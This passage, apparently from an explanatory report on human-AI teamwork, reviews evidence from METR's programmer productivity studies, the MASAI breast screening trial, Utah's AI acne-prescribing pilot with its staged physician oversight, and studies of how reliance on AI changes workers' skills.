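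METR thinks the true time savings were larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

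Saving time is also different from producing more value. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For example, someone might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a day, even though the display was never worth a day's work. Both figures are self-reports, and the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their time savings by about 40 percentage points.

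### Breast cancer screening

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a system in which an AI's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. The AI also helped the radiologists look for cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the main results in January 2026. The table also includes detection rates from the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

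| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. It succeeded, since the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, but it did not establish that AI reduces them. The AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

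The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers. Without AI, the other 1.2 would presumably have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer one round earlier may save a woman's life, but treating one that would never have caused harm injures her needlessly. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless. Results from later screening rounds would help to show how many were.

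MASAI therefore shows augmentation in detection and workload when the "human alone" baseline is two radiologists. The trial did not test the AI alone, but a smaller number of screening trials have. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one of these, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist and an AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI alone found 0.98 times as many as two radiologists (0.93 to 1.04).

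Taken at face value, these figures show complementarity, because the team had the highest detection rate, followed by the two radiologists and then the AI alone. But the differences are small, and a detection rate leaves out false alarms. A health service short of radiologists might still decide to let the AI read alone, even though it did not perform best, because finding nearly as many cancers could be good enough if the radiologists had more urgent work.

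### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to patients who have not visited a doctor. It will last a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, oversight loosens in three stages:

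- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

As long as a physician approves every prescription, Utah can compare the AI's proposals with the final decisions for the same patients. This gives it scores for the AI alone and for the team, which most field studies lack. To score physicians alone, it would need some of them to prescribe without seeing the AI's proposals.

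To justify ending advance approval, Utah would have to show that the AI's proposals are about as good as the prescriptions physicians approve. A high approval rate is not enough, because a physician who trusts the AI may approve its mistakes. Independent dermatologists could assess some of the patients without seeing the proposals. Utah could then count how often the approving physician corrected the AI's mistakes and how often the physician introduced new ones. If corrections clearly outnumber new mistakes, advance approval is still protecting patients.

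A hundred patients is also a small sample. If the AI makes no serious mistakes in 100 cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 cases without one, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. These limits may be acceptable for skin creams, whose side effects are usually mild, but not for more dangerous drugs.

Before physicians stop reviewing every decision, Utah should know whether their reviews catch mistakes. It could add deliberately wrong prescriptions to the records under review and count how many the physicians notice. It should also follow patients long enough to learn whether their acne improved and whether they had side effects, because a reviewer who sees only the patient's answers can't spot a symptom the patient left out.

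The weekly sample has to be large enough to reveal a decline. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and the share of bad ones rises to 2 per cent. The chance that they have checked at least one bad prescription is 33 per cent after one week and 80 per cent after four. Checking more of the unusual cases could reveal problems sooner. If the company replaces the model, the old model's record may no longer apply, which would be a good reason to return to approving every prescription.

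The right comparison also depends on what patients would do without the AI. If many would wait months for an appointment, an AI that prescribes slightly less well than a dermatologist could still leave them better off.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new AI pilots in Utah, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. Each would need its own measurements, because success with acne is weak evidence about either.

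### How a regime can expire

An outcome measured one year may not hold the next. METR's estimates went from a clear slowdown in early 2025 to a probable time saving within about a year, although the programmers and tasks also changed. Better AI is the most obvious reason for such a shift, but changes in the people using it can also contribute.

The customer support agents learned from their tool. When it broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they had it. The improvement was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the chats during breakdowns may have been unusual.

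Learning of this kind makes the AI look less useful in a simple comparison of work with and without it. If an agent solves 2.0 problems an hour before getting the tool and 2.4 with it, the gain is 0.4. If the agent later solves 2.3 with the tool switched off, the comparison suggests a gain of only 0.1, although most of what the agent learned came from the tool. In the theory's terms, the agent now has more of the AI's evidence, so the overlap has risen and the AI's marginal value has fallen.

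Fading skills have the opposite effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent. If such doctors found growths in 30 per cent of examinations with AI, both before and after this decline, the measured benefit of the AI would rise from 1.6 to 7.6 percentage points, although patients examined with AI would be no better off than before.

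The evidence that the doctors lost skill is weak. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths, and the doctors did not find significantly fewer growths per examination or fewer advanced ones. Margondai and colleagues consider the evidence from aviation stronger. Pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A doctor who supervises an AI needs similar skills to notice when it has gone wrong.

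In the customer support study, top agents followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, even though their service became slightly worse. The developer trained the tool on these agents' chats, so later versions could have fewer good original answers to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this during their study.

Pooled averages from meta-analyses can't show how quickly these changes happen, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that theirs do not establish effects on learning or the retention of skills. A hospital could measure these changes by scoring its doctors before it introduces an AI, then having them handle a few randomly chosen cases without it each year. It could compare those yearly scores with the original ones and with the doctors' current scores when using the AI. METR's difficulty in finding programmers willing to work without AI suggests that such tests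 will be easier to arrange before people depend on it.
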